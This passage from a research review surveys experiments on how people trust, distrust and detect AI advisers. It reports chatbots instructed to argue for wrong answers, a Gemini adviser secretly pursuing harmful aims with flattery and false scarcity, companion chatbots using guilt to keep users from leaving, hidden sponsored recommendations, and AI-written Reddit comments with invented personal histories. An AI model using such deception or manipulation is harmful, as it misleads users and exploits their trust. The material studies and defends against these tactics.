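Someone with no confidence in their own answer would switch half the time, and someone who was certain would never switch. In the first experiment, chance would explain switching about 40% of the time, but students who had just watched the adviser get all four questions wrong still followed it significantly more often than that. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference.

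The two experiments took place at different times with different students, so something other than feedback might have caused the contrast. The third experiment addressed this by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not, and the same pattern appeared.

### Bare hints and conversations

In the third experiment, half the students talked to the adviser as before, while the rest saw a single message that stated an answer as correct without giving reasons. Jones and colleagues call these messages hints. They also made it much harder for the adviser to change students' minds on the fifth question. For each student, they used the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. By chance, only about 3% of students should have switched.

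| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of students and hints persuaded 17%. This fits the theories of advice, in which a listener with a firm opinion needs a reason to give it up. But hints, which gave only an answer, still led significantly more students to abandon a correct belief than expected by chance, except when students had seen the hints fail four times.

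The gap between 42% and 17% can't be attributed to reasons alone, because the hints also lacked dialogue. An adviser in conversation could respond to objections for up to five minutes and could flatter the participant. Jones and colleagues had an AI model label the tactics in all the conversations, and flattery was the one most reliably associated with success. When the adviser flattered the participant in its first message, the odds of persuasion were about two and a half times as high. However, flattery wasn't assigned at random, so the adviser may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree. The instructions differed too, since they described the short messages as hints from "an experimental AI assistant" and the other source simply as an adviser. A third group that saw one message with a paragraph of reasons would have separated these explanations. In the experiment with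 Theta, adding such a paragraph raised agreement with wrong answers by only about 5 points. This suggests that dialogue accounts for a good part of the gap, although Theta's paragraphs weren't written to persuade.

There is no clear sign that a bad record damages an adviser that gives no reasons more than one that talks, although this might be expected if bare answers make people suspicious of the adviser. With feedback, a bad record instead of a good one reduced the influence of conversations by 46 points and that of hints by 19. Hints had less influence to begin with, however, and lost a slightly larger share of it (76%, compared with 69%). The planned test found no difference between the two (p = 0.566). On a secondary measure, the change in students' confidence, a bad record hurt conversations more, but the difference was only just significant. With about 50 students in each group, the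 experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

Jones and colleagues suggest that in both cases people treated the adviser as a cue that was either reliable or not, much as they might treat a barometer. On this account, the conversation itself was persuasive and the adviser's record had a separate effect, with no special rapport involved.

### Why noticing errors was not enough

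Students were more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones when they discussed them with the adviser, but not when they only saw hints. When students without feedback disagreed with the adviser on the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 48% if it argued for the wrong one. Right hints did no better than wrong ones (25% and 32%). The bare answers must therefore have seemed about equally plausible, so something in the discussion made the right ones more convincing.

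Jones and colleagues had not planned this analysis. All the right answers came from helpful advisers and all the wrong ones from unhelpful advisers, so the right answers might have benefited from the adviser's good record rather than from a good argument. That seems unlikely, since the record had no effect on the fifth question when there was no feedback. But the timing was inconsistent, because true answers had an advantage from the first question in the second experiment and only later in the third.

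When Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments, they found that the advantage of arguing for the truth over arguing for a falsehood depended on how confident the participant had been, at about 1 percentage point for 50% confidence and 17 points for 90%. Participants who were confident in a correct answer were hard to argue out of it, while unsure participants moved almost as readily towards a falsehood as towards the truth. This agrees with the theoretical point that an explanation helps a user only if she can compare it with something she knows. However, confidence is an imperfect guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who considered themselves experts in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, but those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat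 harder to persuade.

Part of the advantage came from the AI advisers giving in. They had instructions never to change their position, but across the four experiments they conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a right one. Some wrong answers were especially hard to defend. On a question about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its ten-day size, advisers assigned to argue for day five instead of the correct day nine conceded 54% of the time. When advisers argued for wrong answers, they conceded more often if the participant had disagreed from the start (11.0%) than if the participant had agreed (2.6%).

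This bears on the cycle's fourth link, in which users' challenges change the adviser's behaviour. When users disagreed, an adviser instructed to lie sometimes told the truth, which is how a damping loop might begin. That loop may not be dependable, because GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations. Jones and colleagues had dropped the questions that produced the most concessions, but they think GPT-5 was also better at following instructions.

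Students who resisted a false argument did not seem to trust the adviser less afterwards. Without feedback, they rejected about half of the unhelpful adviser's attempts to change their minds on the early questions, but on the fifth they followed its advice as often as other students followed a helpful adviser's. Like Andy in the example from Sperber and colleagues, they seem to have doubted the claim without doubting its source. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, doubts about single answers won't add up to distrust of an AI unless something outside the conversation confirms that the answers were wrong.

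Students' opinions of the advisers did not always match how they used the advice. In the second experiment, students without feedback estimated that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the others, but they followed all three equally. In the first experiment, students with feedback rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still took its advice.

Participants were also poor at working out why the adviser was wrong. They rated two possible causes of its false statements, that it had made errors and that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer (deceit). After the first experiment, the unhelpful adviser averaged 5.7 out of 7 for error and 5.9 for deceit, although all its false positions were deliberate. Its record gave them one clue, since an adviser that was guessing would get four two-option questions all wrong only once in 16 times.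 But an honest adviser with a mistaken idea of physics could also be wrong every time, and five short chats reveal little about motive. Students in the third experiment who talked to an unhelpful adviser without feedback did rate it as more deceptive than a helpful one, but they didn't follow it any less. The loop in which persuasion under challenge leads to distrust requires users to notice that an AI is pressuring them, and these participants mostly couldn't tell whether the adviser was doing that or was simply mistaken.

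The adviser in these experiments lied on purpose and disagreed every time on the fifth question, which few commercial chatbots would do. That made the test severe, but participants had no money at stake and had only five short conversations with the adviser, which made it milder. People who use one chatbot for months may notice more, or may get used to it.

### Algorithm aversion

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had also seen a human forecaster do worse. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. On this view, users could stop consulting a good adviser after seeing a few mistakes, and the lost-learning loop could then keep them from returning.

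The claim has since turned out to be less general. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people often preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person, which they called algorithm appreciation. The two findings are compatible if people favour algorithms at first but become less favourable after seeing them make errors. Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment supports something like this.

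Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants in the study. They assigned each adviser a side to argue, sometimes against the adviser's own opinion, and all 263 people who received advice also got feedback. Over all five questions, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and with the human's answer 65% of the time. The AI was already ahead on the first question, before it had any record. When the adviser disagreed with them on that question, 83% of people switched to the AI's answer and 50% to a human's.

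Errors then reduced the AI's persuasiveness much more than the human advisers'. On the fifth question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time before and 55% if it had been right only half the time. The same difference in record hardly affected human advisers, who persuaded 51% and 45%. This looks like Dietvorst's finding, except, importantly, that the AI did not end up behind the humans. Even with a mixed record, it was at least as persuasive as a human who had been right all four times.

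People may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, which would make its past errors a better guide to its next answer. Jones and colleagues also suggest that human advisers got little credit for being right because they explained themselves badly. In 35% of the conversations where they argued for a true answer, they supported it with a false claim, such as "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". GPT-5 did this about 5% of the time. The study therefore compared a fluent AI with random members of the public, and people might well be more loyal to a doctor or an accountant.

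Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and "is lost rather than gained". The high starting point is well supported. The failure to gain trust may partly reflect a lack of room for improvement, because an adviser that already persuades 83% of people can't gain much. In the fourth experiment, the rise from 83% to 90% after a perfect record was not significant. But in the third experiment's conversations, where the starting point was lower, learning that the adviser had been right seems to have raised trust about as much as learning that it had been wrong lowered it. The helpful adviser persuaded 67% of students with feedback and 38% without, while the unhelpful one persuaded 21% with feedback and 48% without. It seems that people can gain trust in an AI if they learn it was right when they had been sure it was wrong.

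### Trust over twenty-one cases

Five questions are too few to show whether trust returns after it falls. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment in which 68 health professionals, 59 nurses and nine physicians, worked through 21 short fictional cases. Each case came with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, which was right in ten cases and deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected it and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was right. They gained or lost ten points depending on their decision.

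There were two series of cases. Both began with four right recommendations followed by two wrong ones, and later the order differed. These are the average trust ratings, out of 7:

| | Case 1 | Case 5 (first wrong recommendation) | Case 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 5.04 | 3.56 | 3.21 |
| Series B | 4.80 | 3.54 | 4.32 |

Trust ratings fell at the fifth case before participants learned that the recommendation was wrong, so the recommendation itself must have looked less convincing. Over the whole session, trust declined in series A but not in series B. The two series had different cases, and only series B had a time limit, so the comparison does not show why only one group recovered. It does show that trust need not keep falling after an AI makes mistakes.

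Acceptance also stayed high. At the 17th case, when both groups had seen several errors and the recommendation was right, 53 of the 68 participants (78%) accepted it, slightly below the 84% average for right recommendations. A participant's trust in one recommendation also predicted their trust in the next, perhaps because a recent impression carried over or because some people just give high ratings.

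More worryingly, participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, exactly half, even though they rated them about 0.8 points lower than right ones after adjusting for other differences. They rejected 112 of 680 right ones. Overall, they made the right decision about two-thirds of the time, whereas accepting everything would have been right less than half the time. Still, they often accepted wrong advice despite their doubts. The same gap between attitude and behaviour appeared among the students, and here it occurred with regular feedback. This pilot study is weak evidence about hospitals because it included only nine physicians, whose credentials nobody checked. The researchers also counted 50 decisions that participants had not recorded as rejections, though leaving those out barely changes the figures.

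Earlier experiments also found different patterns in how trust changes over time. Choudhury and colleagues cite work by Kahr and colleagues in which trust grew as people kept receiving accurate advice, and work by Yang and colleagues in which people reacted especially strongly to failures. In experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust sometimes fell while the automation was improving, and it was hard to rebuild after people had used a system that performed badly.

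In the experiments on students and clinicians, participants who received feedback learned the correct answer whether or not they had followed the AI. These experiments therefore probably make trust look easier to regain than it is in settings where distrust keeps people from learning whether the AI was right.

### When users want reasons

A user whose trust has fallen may want an explanation that she would have ignored before. TUN's *When Do We Want AI to Explain Itself?* describes an experiment on this by Yuan Sun, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, published in the April 2026 issue of *Computers in Human Behavior*. The researchers built a fake dating site, smartmatch.com, and asked 227 single American adults to use it as if it were real. They told everyone that the site normally produced five "Top Picks" for each user, then showed some people five, some two and others ten.

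People who got the promised five tended to trust the site and felt little need to know how it worked. Those who got ten were curious about the surprise, but a brief explanation was enough to raise their trust. Sun had expected them to be satisfied without one. Those who got two wanted a more detailed explanation before they would trust the algorithm.

The result suggests that users ask for reasons mainly when an AI surprises them, and want the most explanation when it disappoints them. TUN doesn't report how large these effects were, and dating is an unusual subject. Sun points out that people who get an unexpected number of matches may think something is wrong with *them*. The surprise in the experiment also came from the number of matches, whereas a chatbot's unexplained answer may be what the user expected. If people come to expect reasons with every answer, a missing explanation could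 itself disappoint them, as the loop of rising norms requires, but the experiment did not vary that expectation.

In 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues had people search photographs for camouflaged soldiers with the help of an automated aid. People who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable. Telling people why it might make mistakes increased their trust in it and their reliance on it, including when this was unwarranted. In 2016, Kizilcec reported a study of students whose grades on an online course depended partly on an algorithm. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading less, unless it came with an explanation of the procedure. Giving them still more information cancelled the benefit.

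An explanation can therefore repair trust after an error, but this is good only if the adviser deserves trust. In the cycle, an explanation could limit a justified loss of trust as well as a mistaken one.

### Explanations only when trust is low

If people want reasons most when they have lost trust, an adviser could save its explanations for those moments. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this idea in *Adjust for Trust*. Laypeople with university degrees answered two-option school science questions, and medical doctors chose among four diagnoses for fictional patients.

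Participants each worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they made a decision, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. These ratings tracked their trust over time, which ordinary chatbots don't do. Asking for the ratings made little difference to people's decisions. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version for laypeople that overstated its confidence.

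Srinivasan and Thomason first confirmed that these ratings predicted what people would do on the next problem. They looked only at cases where the participant's own decision differed from the AI's. Doctors under-relied on the AI when their trust was low, rejecting 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. They over-relied on the same AI when their trust was high, accepting 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower levels.

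They then divided new participants into three conditions. In one, the AI never explained its answers. In another, it always gave an explanation of three or four sentences. In the third, the explanation appeared only when the participant's last trust rating was 4 or lower. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written the explanations beforehand, arguing as well as it could for each option, right or wrong.

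Explaining only at low trust worked best. Compared with no explanations, it reduced under-reliance at moments of low trust by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and improved participants' final accuracy at those moments by 10% to 19%. Srinivasan and Thomason also found that the combined rate of under-reliance and over-reliance fell by 9% to 38%. Any increase in over-reliance must therefore have been smaller than the fall in under-reliance, so participants weren't just agreeing more with everything.

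Constant explanations were less useful, and among doctors they lowered accuracy. On the science questions with the well-calibrated AI, they even increased under-reliance when trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations met many persuasive ones for answers that the feedback then showed to be wrong, and so stopped believing explanations. This would match, on a small scale, what the loop from training on approval predicts, which is that users learn to ignore an adviser that explains everything fluently. But the comparison is not quite fair, because what participants had seen earlier affected who reached low trust. Somebody who still rated the AI at 3 after a string of explanations may have been harder to win over than somebody who gave the same rating without having seen any.

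Occasional explanations may also have helped because they gave participants time to think. Participants had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision, to encourage them to read the explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a delay at low trust in a separate experiment, using a message that the AI was thinking. It didn't help, but it came before the AI's answer appeared. When trust was high, a ten-second pause after the answer did reduce over-reliance. Nobody tried a pause after the answer when trust was low, so part of the benefit credited to explanations could have come from waiting.

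They also tried the reverse for people who trusted the AI too much. When a participant's rating was 9 or 10, the AI gave a reason why its own answer might be wrong. For one diagnosis of laryngitis, the reason was that the location of the pain might suggest tonsillitis. At moments of high trust, these explanations cut over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Using both kinds of explanation in the same session gave the best overall results.

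The method also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1, tested with 30 laypeople in each condition. The model answered each question ten times, giving its reasoning each time, and gave the most common answer as its advice. When participants' trust was low, they saw one of the model's arguments for that answer, and when it was high, they saw an argument for the other answer, if the model had produced one.

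| | Answers never explained | Explanations adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy at those moments | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This is the closest these experiments come to a working damping loop. A fall in trust changed what the adviser did, and the change made people use its advice again, though their trust may not have returned. Srinivasan and Thomason built this loop, so it doesn't show that ordinary chatbots respond to distrust this way. A company could use the same ratings to find out when its customers were becoming suspicious and reassure them. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using the ratings to manipulate people.

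A chatbot would first have to estimate how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to do this from features of the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been right and how confident it had been. The best of their five methods had a correlation of only 0.51 with participants' trust ratings. None scored above 0.5 at picking out moments of low or high trust, on a scale where 1 means finding all of them without false alarms. The methods did not use anything participants wrote, although a message such as "why?" is a fairly good sign of how much a user trusts the AI.

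## Experiments and a public case of discovered manipulation

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who had watched an AI adviser get four questions wrong couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or lying. The difference matters because a mistake gives people reason to doubt an adviser's ability, and manipulation its motives. Someone who learns that a chatbot manipulated her might stop trusting that chatbot or become warier of AI in general. Or she might think badly of the chatbot but keep taking its advice.

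### The persuasion knowledge model

Researchers usually interpret such discoveries with the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. In this model, people learn over a lifetime how persuaders work and combine this with what they know about the subject and the particular persuader. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket suits him. He takes this as an opinion until he hears her say the same to everyone who tries on something expensive. He then sees the compliment as a sales tactic, a shift that Friestad and Wright called a change of meaning.

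If they are right, manipulation that nobody notices should not reduce trust in the adviser. Once people do notice, they should lose more trust in the adviser's motives than in its competence, since a tactic can be skilful. Under the model, a customer who sees through a tactic may still want the jacket, which is why Friestad and Wright wrote of people "coping" with persuasion.

A chatbot user knows less about the persuasion she faces than the customer does. She has had only a few years to learn how language models persuade, and she may not know whether the model, the company that runs it or an advertiser is trying to persuade her.

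### The DISARM experiment

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 American adults ask an AI for advice while it secretly tried to steer them. Participants first rated how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and how confident they were in each answer. A program then offered each person a few topics on which those ratings had been lowest, and the person chose one to discuss. The topics included overwork and whether to trust companies with personal data.

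The adviser was Google's model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Its instructions were to push a harmful aim related to the topic and never reveal it. For example, it might encourage risky decisions when someone asked about managing money. It could use 17 tactics, such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

Of the participants, 250 used an ordinary chat interface. The other 238 used one called DISARM, which interrupted after the adviser's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM also flagged every reply that used a tactic. Participants could open a flagged reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the tactic named and the hidden aim described. The adviser chose its tactic before writing each reply, so DISARM could display that choice instead of inferring the tactic.

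People's belief in the statement the adviser was promoting rose by an average of 15.3 points without flags and 3.3 points with them, a 78% smaller increase. The gap is half a standard deviation, slightly more than the 0.35 to 0.43 that Banas and Rains found when they pooled earlier studies of preparing people to resist persuasion.

Some of the rise in both groups might have happened without the adviser. The program picked topics that people had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to drift upwards when people rate the same topics again. If drift accounted for 3 points, the flags removed nearly all of the adviser's influence. The 12-point gap between the groups doesn't depend on this, since drift would have affected both.

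Participants then rated the adviser and its advice from 1 to 7, before anyone told them about its instructions:

| | Without flags | With flags | Difference in standard deviations (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| It was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| It was reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 |
| It was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| Its advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 | +0.67 |
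| I plan to act on at least some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

The flags lowered people's opinion of the adviser's character more than their opinion of its competence, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict. People's willingness to act on the advice also fell less than their trust in the adviser's intentions. This could be rational, since the question covered only "some" of the advice, and an adviser with bad motives can still give useful budgeting advice.

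The ratings of the adviser probably overstate how much people changed their minds about it. DISARM had repeatedly shown the flagged group warnings that the adviser was manipulating them, so when they rated it as unethical, they may partly have been repeating what they had just read. The belief ratings are somewhat better evidence, because the interface never labelled the statement under discussion as false.

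### Learning of it afterwards

Smith and colleagues then told everyone that the adviser had been instructed to manipulate them, and what its aim had been. The intention to act on the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63 among people who had seen no flags, and from 3.23 to 2.81 among those who had. The group without flags, who had only just learned the adviser's aim, were still more willing to follow the advice and still thought it more accurate (3.93 against 3.15).

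They may have made up their minds before they heard. A single announcement is also weaker evidence than a series of highlighted phrases, and people who have just given a rating may be reluctant to contradict themselves a minute later. Whatever the reason, a company that admits to manipulation afterwards shouldn't expect the admission to undo the influence.

### What users did with the warning

Smith and colleagues also classified all 1,927 messages that the flagged group sent. Users did not resist in 40.5% of them. They argued with the substance of the advice in 28.4%, but challenged the adviser's motives in only 4.6%. They asked for sources or proof in 1.1%, and in eight messages they told the adviser to stop manipulating them.

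These figures make users look more passive than they were, because each person sent only about eight messages and the first few came before the warning. Smith and colleagues did not classify the other group's messages, so there is no way to tell how much the flags changed people's replies. But some of the messages they counted as pushback may not have been pushback. The 24.0% of messages in which users tried to redirect the adviser include requests for more specific suggestions. In one example, a user asks for the names of particular stocks, which would be cooperation if the adviser was pushing risky investments.

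Users who more often went along with the adviser moved further towards its aim, with a modest correlation of 0.28. People who are hard to persuade probably argue more anyway, so this doesn't show that arguing protected them. Confronting the adviser about its motives was not reliably linked to which way people's beliefs moved.

The damping loop works only if doubt leads users to ask for reasons they can check. Few people in this experiment asked for evidence, even while they could read on screen that the adviser had a hidden aim, although 12.7% of messages questioned its logic. The experiment can't show whether challenging an AI makes it press harder, because this adviser had instructions to back off when people resisted.

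### One adviser or AI in general

Participants rated AI assistants in general, also from 1 to 7, once before the conversation and once after Smith and colleagues had revealed the adviser's aim:

| AI assistants in general | Without flags, before and after | With flags, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Give useful, competent advice | 5.26, 5.04 | 5.22, 4.84 |
| Have users' best interests in mind | 4.60, 4.54 | 4.61, 4.18 |
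| Are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03, 4.52 | 4.83, 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29, 2.99 | 3.47, 3.07 |

Every fall was statistically significant except the one from 4.60 to 4.54, but all were small. No general attitude fell by more than 0.6 points, whereas the two groups' ratings of the adviser itself differed by 1 to 1.8 points. People seem to have directed most of their distrust at the adviser that had given them reason for it.

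The experiment by Smith and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that exposure to a manipulative adviser eroded general trust in AI whether or not people saw flags. Every participant met a manipulative adviser and learned about the manipulation before the second set of ratings, so the fall in trust could have come from the conversation, the announcement or both. Participants might also have been disappointed by the small model even if it had been honest. The experiment can't rule this out because nobody talked to an honest adviser.

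To separate these causes, an experimenter would need both honest and manipulative advisers, and would have to tell only half of each adviser's users that it was manipulating them. If users who heard a false accusation against an honest adviser lost as much trust as those who heard a true one, the warning itself would be causing the loss. False accusations would be common in practice, because a real warning system would have no access to the adviser's plans. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier's agreement with them was barely better than chance.

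### Exposure without discovery

An experiment on advertising comes closer to separating the effect of manipulation from the effect of learning about it. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports on 179 people who used a chatbot that could work personalised advertisements into its answers. They found answers with undisclosed advertisements more credible and helpful than ordinary answers. When the chatbot disclosed the advertising, they found it less trustworthy and more intrusive.

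People lost trust in the chatbot only when they were told about the advertisements. The undisclosed advertisements may have seemed helpful simply because they named actual products. Even with the disclosure, 49% of people noticed no advertisements. If only those who noticed lost trust, their loss must have been about twice the average.

This gives operators an incentive to be dishonest, since users come to trust the dishonest chatbot more and the honest one less. In Milgrom's model, a salesman's silence backfires because buyers know he has something to disclose. But a user who doesn't know that a chatbot carries advertising can't infer anything from its silence.

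According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to the AI summaries in its desktop search results in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The paper also describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which most of the 23 models tested recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator's instructions gently favoured it.

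*Just Ask for a Table* tested four requests that a user could add to her question as a defence against sponsored recommendations. The most effective one cut the rate of these recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. This could start a damping loop, in which suspicion leads a user to ask differently and she gets a better answer. But a user who trusts the chatbot has no reason to add the request, and the earlier experiment suggests that well-placed advertisements would make her trust it more.

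People exposed to misleading explanations also seem to lose little trust when nobody tells them they are being misled. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 questions in random order, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right, and the other 30 were wrong, with explanations designed to mislead. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7, and their average rating fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. They rated answers with honest explanations 0.37 points higher than those with misleading ones, and whether the previous explanation had been honest made almost no difference to their ratings.

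Their general trust in AI barely moved either. At least 62% gave the same answer before and after the session, while 10.1% moved from "somewhat trust" to neutral and 10.9% moved the opposite way. In DISARM, where everyone learned the truth, general attitudes worsened. This difference would be expected if learning the truth lowers trust, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that it is at most a hint.

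Fan and colleagues also report a much larger effect of streaks. Average trust in the next answer was 4.1 after participants detected one misleading explanation, and about 2.0 after they detected ten in a row. It rose from 4.2 to above 5.8 as streaks of honest explanations grew longer. Much of this apparent collapse and recovery in trust follows from how the researchers defined the streaks. They counted a misleading explanation as "detected" when the participant rated it from 1 to 3, so someone who gives low ratings to everything will have long streaks of detection and will also give the next answer a low rating.

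The recovery has a similar problem. Each person saw only ten honest explanations, randomly mixed with 30 misleading ones, so almost no one would have seen ten honest ones in a row. Fan and colleagues treated ratings from 5 to 7 as "non-detection", so the rising line may show runs of high ratings rather than runs of honest explanations. If so, both lines mostly separate trusting people from suspicious ones, and neither shows trust changing. The slow overall decline is better evidence of a change, though it is small.

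### What people notice unaided

DISARM pointed the manipulation out, while Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, looked at how much people notice for themselves. They interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, about "dark patterns", a web design term for tricks that steer users towards things they wouldn't otherwise choose. Each person read 11 short scenarios, each with two possible chatbot replies, one of them manipulative, and said whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive.

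Thirty-one of the 34 participants noticed when a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about bedroom lighting. Only 19 saw anything wrong with a needlessly long reply, and only 17 with excessive flattery. Those who missed a pattern often took it for normal chatbot behavior or looked only at whether the chatbot answered the question. The overall detection rate is unclear because the paper gives two figures that don't match. One is 83% of all cases, and the other is an average of about 7.5 out of 11 patterns per person, which would be 68%. Both are probably higher than the rate in real life, since participants saw a non-manipulative reply beside the manipulative one and an interviewer asked them about deception.

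In one scenario, the chatbot praises a user for giving up medication and describes the decision as a spiritual awakening. One participant found this heart-warming until she compared it with the other reply, which recommended seeing a doctor, and then felt that the first had deceived her. Her change of mind is a clear case of what Friestad and Wright call change of meaning. Other participants also said they felt betrayed or lied to once they understood what a reply had been doing.

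People who recognised the manipulation still preferred the manipulative reply in 18.4% of cases. The share was 3.2% for product recommendations and 32% for flattery. One person thought the flattery was manipulative, "just not in a bad way". He could be right about a compliment, but an adviser that flatters people about their plans may also fail to point out flaws in them.

Participants also disagreed about whom to blame, which may affect how far distrust spreads. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 people blamed the company and eight blamed the model. When a chatbot seemed to have made up academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. A user who blames the company has a reason to distrust its other products and try a competitor's, but one who thinks language models in general behave this way has no reason to expect a competitor's to be better. Shi and colleagues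 didn't ask about trust in other systems, so this is a guess.

An earlier study, *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024), tested whether a general warning is enough. In a quiz game at two public events, players could get hints written by the language model Llama 2. They knew that hints might mislead them, but not that more than a third did. They followed 459 of the 1,373 misleading hints, or 33%. Each question had four options, so a player who knew nothing and ignored the hints would have picked the suggested answer 25% of the time. More tellingly, players who had already chosen the right answer switched to the wrong one about 17% of the time after seeing a misleading hint.

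Players who had seen a larger share of truthful hints trusted later hints more and caught fewer of the misleading ones. An occasional lie is therefore most likely to go unnoticed when it comes from a mostly truthful adviser, and knowing that lies are possible doesn't help much in spotting one. Wilczyński and colleagues found no sign that players at a machine-learning conference did better than those at a mathematics event attended mainly by high-school students, though the conference supplied only 48 of the 314 games.

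### Staying and leaving

Participants in the DISARM experiment had to send at least seven messages, so they couldn't reject the adviser simply by leaving. Companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners, allow a better test. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user on six of these apps, chat briefly and say goodbye. On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies to these goodbyes used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. On the sixth, a wellness app, none of 200 did.

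They then had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and send a farewell. Jessie's reply was either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. People could end the conversation at once or keep chatting:

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint that she has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
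| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Plea that she exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

All five lines kept people longer, and enjoyment did not explain why. The hint worked by making people curious. All five also made people angry enough to send more messages, though anger didn't make them stay longer. Three-quarters of those who replied repeated that they were leaving. One wrote "weirdo...", and another asked whether Jessie was threatening them.

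In a further experiment, the same kinds of farewell that kept people chatting longer also made them more likely to call the chatbot manipulative, to say they would stop using the app and to say they would speak badly of it. Needy and coercive lines had the worst effects. De Freitas and colleagues measured the intention to leave, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have deleted the app. The people who spent 15 minutes with Jessie also had no attachment to lose.

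A company that judged its chatbot by the number of messages users sent would mistake the angry replies for success. If it tuned the chatbot to increase that number, the chatbot would become more manipulative and users would have more reason to distrust it. This loop would reinforce itself, and the company would not see the distrust until people canceled their subscriptions.

Politeness may also keep people from acting on distrust. In the conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, 42.8% of people answered politely, and some offered to come back later. Smith and colleagues cite work on human advisers by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in which people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but complied with it more. Turning down the advice would have looked like an accusation. If users feel even a little of this embarrassment towards a chatbot, a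 disclosure could lower their trust without changing their behaviour, or could even make them comply more.

### The r/changemyview experiment

The best-known public case took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there without telling the forum's users, although its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

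Some accounts invented personal histories to suit their arguments. One posed as a male victim of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a model first estimated the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to that person. The posters had asked for arguments, and many of the comments may have contained good ones, but the invented histories served as evidence that readers couldn't check and would have felt cruel questioning.

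In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of ordinary members' comments. They also reported that no member had raised a suspicion that an AI was writing them, so people who had come to the forum to examine arguments closely apparently didn't notice. These results never went through peer review, and the baseline included every hasty human comment, so the comparison may overstate how persuasive the models were.

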